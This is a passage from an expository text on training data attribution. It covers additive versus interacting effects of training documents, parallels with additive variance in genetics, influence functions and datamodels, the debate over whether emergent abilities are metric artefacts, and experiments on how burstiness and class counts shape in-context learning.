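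Researchers often score attribution methods by rank correlation, which measures only how well the predictions order the outcomes. When Ilyas and colleagues removed selected groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures, the predicted and real effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 and an ordinary correlation of 0.96. Unlike the rank correlation, the ordinary correlation can be squared to give the share of variance in the real effects that a straight line through the predictions explains, which is 92% across all the removals.

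A datamodel's rank correlation can be much higher than the additive share of the variance. Suppose a model's score doubles for each of ten documents in its training set, and the developer includes each with probability one half. A linear datamodel ranks every training set correctly, because including more of these documents always raises the score. Its rank correlation is 1, but the additive share is only 59%. Researchers using nonlinear datamodels test for interactions more directly, by checking whether adding interaction terms improves the predictions.

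### The same dispute in genetics

Hill and colleagues report that additive variance typically accounts for over half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for close to all of it. Some of their evidence comes from twins. Fraternal twins are genetically about half as similar as identical twins, so if gene effects add and upbringing has no separate influence, the correlation between fraternal twins should be about half that between identical twins. Interactions would push it below half. Across 86 traits that one Australian laboratory had studied, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared upbringing could raise the fraternal correlation relative to the identical one and so hide some interaction, but Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so exactly.

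They also show that additive variance can be large even when genes interact strongly. In one of their models, an allele raises the trait in people with one version of a second gene and lowers it in people with another version. If both genes have alleles at a frequency of 50%, these effects cancel out and none of the genetic variance is additive. If the frequency is 10%, 88% of the variance is additive, because most people have the same version of the second gene and the first gene therefore has much the same effect in them. In the evolutionary models that Hill and colleagues consider most relevant, most alleles are either rare or almost universal, which favours additive variance.

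Another of their models has the same algebra as interchangeable documents. Any one of several alleles is enough to produce the trait, and with L genes a person has 2L chances to carry one. When the allele frequency is one half, the additive share of the genetic variance is 2L/(2^(2L) − 1), the same as for 2L documents when any one is enough. For two genes, this is 4/15, or 27%.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, accept that additive variance is usually large but deny that it shows how genes act. The fitting procedure attributes as much variation as it can to additive effects and only the remainder to interaction. Huang and Mackay reversed this order. One of their formulas assumes full dominance, meaning that one copy of an allele has the same effect as two, and another is built on interactions between pairs of genes. In simulations, each formula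 almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, regardless of how the genes acted.

Huang and Mackay then tried the formulas on human height data. They assumed that the rarer allele was always recessive, and for the interaction formula they paired genetic markers at random. Both formulas explained a substantial part of the variance, and their estimates were higher than the additive one. By the usual reasoning, this would show that additive gene action is unimportant for height, a conclusion they also reject.

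The same problem arises with two documents. Suppose A and B act separately, each adding 1 to a score. A researcher who believes in interactions fits a formula with a single term, which is 1 if both documents are present and 0 otherwise. This formula captures 67% of the variance at an inclusion rate of one half, and 95% at a rate of 90%. A linear formula captures the same shares when the score rises only if both documents are present, because the squared correlation between two quantities is the same whichever one is used to predict the other. A good fit therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Only an additive share of exactly 100%, with documents included independently, would rule out interactions on the chosen scale.

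*Open problems in human trait genetics* distinguishes biological epistasis, in which genes interact inside an organism, from statistical epistasis, in which their effects depart from a linear model across a population. Hill and colleagues make a strong case that statistical epistasis is often small. Breeders who select parents by their additive effects can rely on this without knowing how the genes work. But statistical epistasis isn't always small. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* describes yeast from a laboratory cross, grown in ten conditions. After 72 hours, genetic differences accounted for 95–99% of the variance, but additive effects accounted for only 38% in one condition and at most 76% in any.

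Unlike most geneticists, a researcher who trains models can change the inclusion rate and fit the datamodel again. If documents act separately, their coefficients should stay the same apart from estimation error, whereas those of the dictionary and the grammar rise with the inclusion rate. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at different rates predicted different kinds of removals well. This suggests that the training images interact, although the number of trained models also varied with the rate.

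### Additive on one scale but not on another

Whether documents interact also depends on how the researcher scores the model. Suppose a developer adds document A, document B or both to a corpus and tests four models on answers that are ten tokens long. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting a whole answer right is the per-token accuracy to the tenth power:

| Added documents | Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens |
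|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.107 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.197 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.197 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.349 |

Each document adds 0.05 to per-token accuracy whether or not the other is there, so the interaction is 0. Each document alone adds 0.090 to exact match, but together they add 0.241. The interaction is 0.062, about a quarter of the joint gain. For the logarithm of exact match, the interaction is slightly negative, at −0.035. A and B can therefore look independent, complementary or slightly redundant in the same four models, depending on the measure.

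Saunshi and colleagues suggest that linear datamodels work partly because of the choice of scale. Ilyas and colleagues chose to record each classifier's margin rather than just whether it was right, partly because a right-or-wrong score discards information about the classifier's confidence, and partly because their linear fitting method doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes. A margin can also keep growing after the probability of the right answer is close to 1.

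Suppose ten related training pictures help a classifier recognise a test picture, and the classifier's log-odds of being right (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) equal the number of related pictures in its training data minus 5. With all ten, the probability of a right answer is 99.3%. Removing one lowers that probability by 1.1 percentage points, and ten such effects add up to 11 points, but removing all ten lowers it by 98.7 points. On the log-odds scale, removing one picture lowers the total by 1 and removing all ten lowers it by 10. Saunshi and colleagues prove that such effects are additive in log-odds, and that in an extreme version of the example a group's effect on accuracy can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' effects.

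For two documents that each always help, some rescaling will make their effects additive. Any increasing function keeps the four scores in order, and within that order we can stretch or shrink the gaps until they match. But one scale has to work for every document in the corpus, and some interactions survive every such rescaling:

- If A raises the score without B and lowers it with B, its effect has opposite signs on every scale.
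- If A makes no difference without B but helps with B, its effect is zero in one case and positive in the other on every scale. The dictionary and the grammar interact in this way, and so do two copies of a phrasebook.
- If A helps more than B without C, but B helps more than A with C, no fixed amounts for A and B can reproduce both orderings.

However, a coarse test can miss a real effect. Suppose the dictionary alone raises per-token accuracy from 1% to 20%. The exact-match rate on ten tokens would still be about one in ten million, which any ordinary test would record as zero. Rescaling those zeros can't recover the improvement, so the researcher has to test the models again with a finer measure.

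### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

A well-known dispute about larger models involves the same point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls an ability emergent if models perform at random up to a certain size and then do much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If per-token accuracy rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9 over five models, the exact-match rate on ten tokens is 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The ability seems to appear suddenly in the last two models, although per-token accuracy improves steadily.

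A pass mark can have an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that grows steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. If a test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size.

Critics reply that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, as training progressed. It measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three improved only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures,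 including word length and vocabulary.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks on which jumps remain, such as modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also objects to the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues use. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not meet the test's threshold for emergence, even though the last step looks like a jump.

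The metric explanation is convincing for exact match on long answers, where simple arithmetic produces the jump. It doesn't explain the jumps on MMLU and C-Eval, which also appear when performance is measured by the probability of the right answer. If that probability really stays flat until the loss is low enough, the same document could be useless early in training and useful later. That would be an interaction between the document and what the model had already learned, and no rescaling of the probability would remove it.

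If an ability grows smoothly with model size, that doesn't mean training documents act separately. If accuracy is the product of a vocabulary score and a grammar score, for instance, it rises smoothly when both scores do, even though the documents that teach one are useless without those that teach the other. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but his evidence is about how abilities grow with model size.

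## How strongly do training examples interact in practice?

To measure interaction directly, researchers would have to retrain a model without each example in a group in turn, and again without the whole group. Most studies instead estimate the separate effects with influence functions and add them up. If the sum differs from the group's joint effect, the difference can come from interaction, errors in the estimates or the randomness of training.

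In 2019, Koh and colleagues compared the summed influences of training examples in a group with the effects of retraining without that group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the sums can rank groups well but still be far wrong about how much removing each group changes the model.

This can happen in the earlier model, whose single weight is the mean of its training numbers. If a researcher removes 30% of the numbers, summed influences predict only 70% of the true change, because they are calculated by dividing by the original count rather than the count that remains. The proportion is the same for every group of that size, so the sums still rank the groups perfectly. This is a mild form of interaction, since each number has more effect on the mean once others are removed. Koh and colleagues analysed the gap between predicted and true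 changes with an approximation that accounts for how a removal changes the curvature of the loss.

Basu and colleagues' second-order terms also improve the estimate of how far the model's weights move. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, object that the correction leaves out how the behaviour of interest responds to that movement. They add that a neural network's best weights may not change smoothly as a group of examples counts for less in training, which makes the correction unstable. Basu and colleagues reported that it worked less well on nonlinear models.

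### A term for every pair

Heo and colleagues keep the simple estimate of how the weights move and look more closely at the test loss. Write uᵢ for H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ), which is N times the shift in the weights that influence functions predict from removing example i out of N. For a group S, they estimate the change in a test loss f as

(1/N) Σ ∇f · uᵢ + (1/2N²) Σ κ(i, j), with κ(i, j) = uᵢ · H_f uⱼ,

where H_f describes how sharply the test loss curves around the trained weights. The first sum is the usual additive estimate. The other runs over all pairs of examples in the group, counting each pair in both orders and each example with itself.

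Suppose a model has one weight θ, its test loss is θ²/2, and training has left θ at 0, the best value. Removing either of two examples shifts θ by 1 and raises the loss by 0.5, and removing both adds the two shifts together. If the shifts are in the same direction, removing both examples raises the loss by 2, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate effects. The examples are then redundant, because each partly makes up for the other's absence. If the shifts are in opposite directions, they cancel and the change in loss is 0, which is 1 less than the sum. The examples are then complementary, because either one does harm without the other. An ordinary influence function predicts no change in any of these cases, because the slope of the test loss at θ = 0 is zero.

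Heo and colleagues tested the formula against retraining on six combinations of model and data. They used logistic regression and a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits, small networks on pictures of clothing and on two sets of numerical measurements, and a larger image classifier, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10. In each case they removed 50 groups of examples, usually 400 per group, and recorded the change in average test loss.

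The additive estimates ranked the groups well on MNIST but had almost no rank correlation with the retraining results in the harder cases. Adding the pair terms improved the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction gave erratic results, and adding it to the pair terms either made little difference or made the results much worse.

These results show that additive estimates can fail badly, but they probably overstate how often. Heo and colleagues chose groups they expected to be difficult, each containing one example and the 399 others for which the model gave the most similar outputs. The pair terms also include each example's pairing with itself, which corrects the estimate for that example alone, so some of the improvement may not come from interaction between examples.

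### Random groups are easier

Choi and colleagues removed random groups instead, and found that additive estimates were already accurate. They used 100 groups and 100 test examples in each of three settings: logistic regression on pictures of dogs and fish, a small network on MNIST, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the real changes that the predictions explain. R² falls if the predictions are the wrong size, even when their order is right.

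The median R² of the additive estimate was 0.891 with 30% of the dog and fish pictures removed, and 0.965 with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed. An estimate that is wrong only about the size of the changes could have an R² close to 0.891. In the example of the mean, where the estimate is always 70% of the true change, R² would be about 0.91 even though the ranking is perfect.

To improve on the additive estimate, Choi and colleagues split each group into two clusters whose members push the weights in similar directions. They sum the effects within each cluster, then reweight each sum using a formula that accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed. This raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for the dogs and fish, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with 10% of the data removed, a single correction factor for the whole group already gave 0.993. Using two clusters raised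 this only to 0.995, so differences within the group could explain little more.

For their reference, however, they started from the trained model instead of retraining, removed the group's examples from its loss, and optimised it again with penalties for changing its outputs or weights too much. Their high scores therefore show that effects are nearly additive close to the trained model, which is a weaker claim than additivity under retraining.

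Both teams used the same kind of network and removed about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (400 and 500 pictures out of 50,000). One team removed similar pictures, retrained the network and measured the average test loss. The other removed random pictures, used an approximation instead of retraining and measured the loss on single test pictures. The results can't show how much each of these differences mattered, but there is good reason to think that the similarity of the pictures did.

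The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. Suppose removing any one document raises a loss by 0.001, and every pair of documents adds a further 0.00001 when both are missing:

| Documents removed | Sum of separate effects | Added by pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0495 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.995 |

Interactions are negligible for ten documents and dominate for a thousand. In a random group, some pairs are redundant and others complementary, so much of the total interaction cancels out. In a group of similar documents, most pairs interact in the same direction, so the total keeps growing as the group gets larger. At a thousand documents, the formula may be inaccurate because it leaves out interactions among three or more documents.

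### Is redundancy more common than complementarity?

Heo and colleagues prove that in a two-class classifier, the interaction between two similar examples depends on their labels. Two similar pictures of a 4 are redundant because the model learns much the same thing from each, while a 4 and a 9 that look alike are complementary because the model learns from the two together where the boundary between the digits lies. When they averaged the interactions measured in ordinary image data over pairs of classes, the most redundant pairs came from the same class and the most complementary ones were lookalikes from different classes.

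Redundancy has a larger practical effect, because the examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble one another. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, additive scores are attractive because researchers can compute them once for a test question and then take as many of the top examples as they want. Heo and colleagues tried this on a pool of 5,000 digit examples. Small sets chosen by additive scores consisted almost entirely of a few digits, and models trained on them did worse than models trained on random sets. Sets chosen with the pair terms included were about as varied as random ones, and models trained on them did better than those trained on random sets.

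They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. For each of seven tests, they selected the examples expected to help most with that test. The average test score was 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest additive scores, and 66.9 when the selection also used the pair terms. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three scores were 46.8, 19.4 and 52.7. Two methods that selected examples only by their resemblance to the test scored higher on GSM8K, at about 58.

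The Llama result is indirect evidence of redundancy. Heo and colleagues didn't measure the effect of each example alone, so they couldn't compare the sum of those effects with the joint effect. But redundancy is the natural explanation for the gap between the two influence methods, because they used the same gradients and differed only in the pair terms, which penalise a candidate for resembling examples already chosen.

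The strongest evidence of complementarity comes from tasks designed to require it. On ordinary data, studies have found redundancy more often than complementarity, but this may partly reflect what researchers looked for. They can find redundant documents by searching for similar ones, but this search could miss complementary documents. For example, a model might need both a dictionary and a grammar, which may have little text in common.

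### Datamodels with interactions

Researchers fit datamodels to the results of retraining, so datamodels can capture effects that influence functions miss. The simplest way to include interactions is to add a coefficient for every pair of documents, or for every pair and every set of three. With 24 documents or groups of documents, a model that includes both pairs and sets of three has 2,325 coefficients, and the number rises steeply as the corpus grows.

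Kernel datamodels, which Zhang and colleagues applied to attribution in 2026, avoid listing the combinations. A common version predicts the outcome for a new training set from the outcomes for similar ones. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* instead builds its predictions from products. In one version, the formula is a sum of a few terms of the form

(α₁ + β₁x₁)(α₂ + β₂x₂) … (αₙ + βₙxₙ),

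where xᵢ again shows whether group i is in the training set (1) or not (0). If a model needs both a dictionary and a grammar, its score is x₁x₂, which is one such product. If either of two phrasebooks is enough, the score is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which takes two. Each product has only 48 coefficients for 24 groups, yet it can describe an ability that requires all 24. Another version links the groups in a chain, so that the effect of each can depend on those before it.

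The paper tested these datamodels on a task with strong interactions by design. A small transformer had to carry out three steps in a row, such as starting from 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. Different groups of training data taught different steps, and some groups taught the same one. A model therefore needed several groups together, but could often do without any particular one. After training a separate transformer on each of 1,024 subsets of the 24 groups, the researchers got these errors:

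| Datamodel | Error on new subsets | Error when every source of one step is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and groups of three | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Chain | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The errors on new subsets are normalised. If the scale is the usual one, where always predicting the average gives an error of 1, the linear datamodel explains about a third of the variance and the chain about 93%. The task was designed to suit the paper's method, so these numbers show how strong interactions can be rather than their typical strength.

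Adding groups of three slightly improved the predictions for new subsets, but the right-hand column shows that it made them much worse when every source of one step was removed. A good average fit is therefore not enough for developers who want to know what removing all the grammars would do. They need to test that removal, or something close to it.

Interactions mattered less in two fine-tuning experiments on less artificial tasks. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on different subsets of facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel had an R² of 0.579 on new subsets, and adding terms for pairs lowered it to 0.565. A single product-based datamodel reached 0.668, and an average of several reached 0.734. The standard deviations across 15 ways of splitting the data ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so the improvement from a single product-based datamodel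 is encouraging but modest. The average had an extra advantage because averaging reduces random error, and the linear datamodel was not averaged.

The other experiment used AG News, a standard set of news articles that a model sorts by topic. After 128 training runs, the median error in estimating Shapley values was 0.356 with a linear datamodel and 0.329 with the chain. Across different numbers of runs, polynomial and kernel datamodels did better overall than the product-based ones. According to the paper, sorting text by topic does not necessarily involve the kind of interaction its method describes best.

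A linear datamodel explained over half the variance in the sport and music experiment and did nearly as well as the alternatives on AG News. It clearly failed only on a task that researchers had built from steps a model must combine. In-context learning may well be more like that task than like sorting news, since a model has to find the examples in its prompt, work out what they have in common and apply it to a new case. But no experiment described here tested whether a model learns those steps from different documents.

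### Influence that changes during training

A document's effect can also depend on what the model has already learned. Neural networks often learn in stages, and the same example may help in one stage and do harm in the next. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that attribution should follow influence throughout training.

Their method measures the loss on each example across many sets of weights close to the model's own at a given moment. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, emphasizing one example more in training should lower the loss on the other. If one loss tends to rise when the other falls, the added emphasis should raise the loss on the other example.

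This leads to a prediction about the transition between two stages. Let π be the share of the nearby weights that already belong to the new stage. The transition adds

π(1 − π) × (change in loss on example i) × (change in loss on example j)

to the usual covariance between the two losses. If the new stage lowers both losses by 2, this term is 0.36 when π is 10%, reaches 1 when π is 50%, and falls back to 0 once the transition is complete. If the new stage lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative. Influence should therefore peak during transitions and can change sign.

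Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Giving more weight to "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was separating animals from plants, because both are animals, but hurt while it was separating mammals from birds. The influence between mammals and birds peaked when the network began to tell them apart.

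To test the predictions, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without "dog" and compared its losses on other examples with those of the original network at each point in training. The differences rose, fell and changed sign much as predicted. Lee and colleagues also left an example out for only part of the training, and the loss changed most when they removed it during the stage where its influence was highest.

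They also studied Pythia, a family of language models released for research, and measured the influence of individual tokens. Influence changed sign and peaked there too, and some of the changes coincided with the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and predicts the token that followed it. This is a simple form of learning from the prompt, so these changes are directly relevant to where in-context learning comes from.

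The match in timing doesn't show that particular tokens caused the circuit to form. Retraining the model without them during that period would be a stronger test. But if a document's influence changes sign during training, a single score can hide a period when the document was useful. This limits any method that uses only the finished model, even if it includes terms for pairs of documents.

### Does interaction depend on the size of the model?

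Most of these experiments used small models because they required so many training runs. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether changes to the training data affect small and large models in the same way. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different corpora. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four were selected automatically. They compared the models' losses on six collections of test text.

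The corpora that gave a large model a low loss usually did the same for a small one. This held even for models with 57 million parameters, which took 1/175 as much computing power to train as those with 760 million. The losses of the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable predictors on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. On two other tests, small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still closely tracked those of the large models.

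The ten corpora could rank in the same order for small and large models even if only the large models gained something extra from combining two sources, so agreement between the rankings does not measure interaction. To measure it, the researchers would have had to train models of each size on two sources separately and together, and compare the gains.

Khaddaj and colleagues also computed additive scores for image classifiers of different sizes and used them to predict the losses of the largest one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, predictions from the largest classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with its real losses across random training subsets. Scores from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller gave correlations of at least 0.19. A small classifier can therefore be used in place of a large one to compute the scores here, but the predictions were weak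 at every size.

Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the 0.21 to the limits of current estimation methods and the randomness of training. A perfectly additive model could score just as low for those reasons, so the figure doesn't show that interactions account for most of the variation. The shift from shared words to shared themes in Grosse and colleagues' study suggests that influence may also change with model size. If larger models connect documents by theme, more documents could be redundant or complementary than in smaller models, though none of these studies measured this.

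### From small experiments to pretraining

Image classifiers are a poor guide to the pretraining of a large language model. Heo and colleagues trained theirs for 50 to 200 passes through the data, whereas language models are usually pretrained on most of their text only once or a few times. The classifiers also learned one narrow task from labelled pictures. General findings, such as that similar examples are redundant, are likely to carry over, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers.

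Fine-tuning experiments use larger models and real text, but they leave out the interactions that matter most here, which are those with the pretraining text. Every fine-tuned copy of Qwen2-7B starts from the same pretrained weights. If a fact about music is useful only because of something in the pretraining text, the experiment measures its usefulness as an effect of the fact alone. The experiment can't detect the pretraining text's contribution because that text doesn't vary, just as a heritability study can't detect the contribution of a diet that everyone in the population eats.

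The small transformers trained from scratch don't have this problem, and they show that strong interactions can arise in the same kind of network that language models use. We still don't know how common such interactions are in a real corpus. Researchers could find out for a few large sources of text by training four models for each pair: one with neither source, one with each source alone, and one with both. This would take much less compute than testing individual documents, and they could repeat it at several model sizes.

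If the individual scores are accurate, additive attribution is probably good enough to rank the likely effects of removing small, random samples of documents. It is less reliable for predicting the size of those effects, and it can fail completely when the documents resemble one another. Even a small share of the corpus can contain many similar documents. Matlin and colleagues sorted OLMo3-7B's web text into 576 bins by topic and format. If the bins were equal in size, each would be less than 0.2% of the corpus but could still hold about two million documents on the same topic and in the same format. Adding up the scores of those documents would be a poor way to predict what the model would lose without them.

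## What did experiments on burstiness and rare classes find?

Chan and colleagues built training sets that differed in one statistical property and compared the models trained on them. They didn't score documents.

The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 examples of each. A training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its number label, then a ninth character, the query, whose label the model had to predict. Each character, or class, normally kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels.

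In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight, so the model could also find the answer in the context. A second class also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random. With 1,600 classes, the query's class would appear in the context of only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the model had to rely on its weights.

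Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 weights for 500,000 steps, and repeated each experiment three or five times. Memorising and copying gave the same answer on bursty sequences, so the training data didn't determine which the model would use. The separate tests of in-context and in-weights learning showed which it relied on more. Guessing would score 50% on the in-context test and usually 1 in 1,600 on the in-weights test.

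### Burstiness, classes, labels and handwriting

Increasing the share of bursty sequences or the number of classes improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With 90% of sequences bursty, going from 100 classes to 1,600 made the model rely more on the context. Each class also became 16 times rarer, but this doesn't fully explain why the model memorised less. When compared at the same number of exposures per class, the model trained on 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorise them.

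Chan and colleagues then rotated and mirrored the characters to make 12,800 classes, which improved in-context learning further. The larger number of classes may not explain all of this gain, because the same shape could now have several labels. A circle, for example, looks the same after any rotation.

In another experiment, each class had several possible labels, and each sequence used one of them consistently. The context therefore showed the correct label, which often differed from a memorised one. Increasing the number of labels per class by itself made the model learn more from the context.

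The last of these experiments varied the images within a class. At one extreme, a class was a single image, and at the other it was the full set of 20 drawings by different people. To the researchers' surprise, more variation strengthened in-context learning, although it made the characters harder to recognise. The variation interfered with memorising more than with finding a match in the context.

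### Does skew cause in-context learning?

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of skew by varying the exponent of Zipf's law while keeping 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences. In-context learning was strong when all classes were equally common, and it declined as the skew increased. People sometimes summarise this work as showing the opposite, that a skewed distribution, like that of words in English, causes in-context learning.

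Skewed class frequencies let the model both learn from context and memorise some classes. With no skew, it learned from context but memorised nothing. With a skew exponent of 1, it did well on the in-context test and also memorised the ten most common classes. It did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent.

The class frequencies may explain why. If all 12,800 classes are equally common, any ten supply 0.08% of the examples. The ten most common supply 29% at an exponent of 1 and 94% at an exponent of 2. At 1, most examples come from classes too rare to memorise. At 2, the other classes appear so rarely that a model that memorises ten labels is nearly always right and gains little from using the context.

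Whether skew helps therefore depends on what it is compared with, as it did with Northcott's fertilisers. A skewed distribution over 12,800 classes weakens in-context learning compared with making those classes equally common. It may well strengthen in-context learning compared with using only 100 equally common classes, because it includes thousands of rare ones. That improvement would be due to the rare classes, and skew is only one way of including them.

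The coexistence result is also limited because the in-context test measures only which of the two labels in the prompt the model scores higher. When Chan and colleagues let the model choose among all the labels it knew, the models trained with an exponent of 1 did less well because they picked a label from the prompt less often, but they still did clearly better than chance.

### How much of the ability is due to burstiness?

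Chan and colleagues report that in-context learning requires both burstiness and a large number of classes. Their results can therefore be plotted like a norm of reaction, with the number of classes in place of the genotype and burstiness in place of the environment. In-context learning rises steeply with burstiness when there are 1,600 classes, and should rise much less steeply when there are few.

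The published results don't include every combination of burstiness and number of classes. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which reprints the results, reports that experiments varying the number of classes used 90% bursty sequences, and those varying burstiness used 1,600 classes. The flatter line for few classes is therefore an inference from the finding that both properties are necessary.

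Any measure of burstiness's importance therefore depends on how many of the training sets have many classes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model scores 100% on the in-context test if its training data are bursty and have many classes, and 50% otherwise. A researcher who always uses many classes will find that burstiness accounts for all the variation in scores, while one who always uses few will find that it accounts for none. If half the training sets are bursty and half, independently, have many classes, burstiness accounts for a third of the variation, as diet did in the imaginary disorder when both causes had a frequency of one half.

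Real scores are less tidy, but Chan and colleagues' experiments likewise show only how much difference burstiness makes in a particular transformer trained on 1,600 classes.

Even a single property of the training data can either help or hurt in-context learning. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning reached a higher peak when they raised the number of images per class from 10 to 20. But with 1,600 classes, the peak was lower with 160 images per class than with 20. Spreading the same 256,000 images over 12,800 classes, with 20 in each, worked much better.

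### Transformers and recurrent networks

The network's design matters too. Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. They used 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences, and tried 15 combinations of training settings for each version. No recurrent network did better than chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks were similar in size to the transformers but not identical. The larger of the LSTMs, a common recurrent design, had about 630,000 weights.

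A bigger search overturned the strongest form of this result by showing that recurrent networks can learn this task from bursty data, though they seldom do. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tried 13 network designs on the same kind of task, in 1,512 training runs. All three recurrent designs learned in context in their best runs when 90% or all of the sequences were bursty, but they failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky training settings. No design learned in context when none of the sequences were bursty.

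The study also found that a small transformer with the design of Llama 2 strongly favoured the context when half the sequences were bursty, while one with the older GPT-2 design did so consistently only when 90% were. An engineer who raised burstiness from 50% to 90% would probably conclude that it matters a great deal for GPT-2's design and much less for Llama 2's.

### A race between memorising and copying

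*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) reproduced these effects in a far simpler two-layer network, using random points instead of handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared abruptly when the network formed an induction head, which works like the induction circuit in Pythia. In the first layer, each label picks up information about the item just before it. In the second, the query attends to the label whose item matches it and copies that label.

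Reddy suggests that memorising and copying develop at different speeds, and that once one of them brings the loss close to zero, the other has little left to improve. More classes and more variation slow memorising down, while more matching examples in the context speed copying up. With an exponent of 1, the network quickly memorises the common classes, but the rare ones keep causing errors until the induction head forms. With a higher exponent, the rare classes cause too few errors for the induction head to form.

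There is a rival explanation, in which a network turns to the context because it has run out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested it with a one-layer transformer and a simplified model of that network. In the simplified model, the ability to learn from the context depends on two numbers. β is how sharply the query focuses on a matching item, and w is how strongly the network relies on the label it finds there. Early in training they change at the rates

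dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − bw) and dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β,

where N is the number of items in the context and b is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c, the average probability that the memorising part of the network gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half, when the network has memorised nothing. If memorising reduces it to 0.05, copying develops at a tenth of the speed, and if it reaches 0 first, copying never develops.

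Nguyen and Reddy found a sharp threshold at about 10,000 labelled items in the training set. Their transformer memorised when the set had far fewer items and learned from the context when it had far more. Speed explained the switch in this network, though they note that capacity may be the limit in others.

Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether a run memorised or learned from the context, and hardly any runs fell in between. If half the models score 100% and half score 50%, the average is 75%, although no model scores near that. For a corpus near the threshold, the statistics of the data can't explain why one model has the ability and another lacks it.

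### An ability that fades

In-context learning can disappear with further training. Chan and colleagues had noticed that it sometimes declined late in training, but only when some sequences weren't bursty. Copying can't solve those sequences, so the decline is easy to understand. Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer than before. In-context learning emerged, peaked and then disappeared, even though copying would have solved the whole training task. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the disappearance.

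The training data affected how fast in-context learning faded. With more classes, it peaked higher and declined more gently. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably and also gave a gentle decline. At an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. A moderately skewed training set may therefore look worse than a uniform one early in training and better much later.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern in another artificial task. A solution that took longer to learn but fitted the training data better gradually displaced one that also worked on new data.

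The solution a network settles on sometimes combines memorising with use of the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer transformer used its weights to choose among the labels in the prompt. Suppose the network has learned in training that a character has the label 24. It picks 24 if that label appears anywhere in the prompt, even beside a different character, but does little better than chance if the label is missing.

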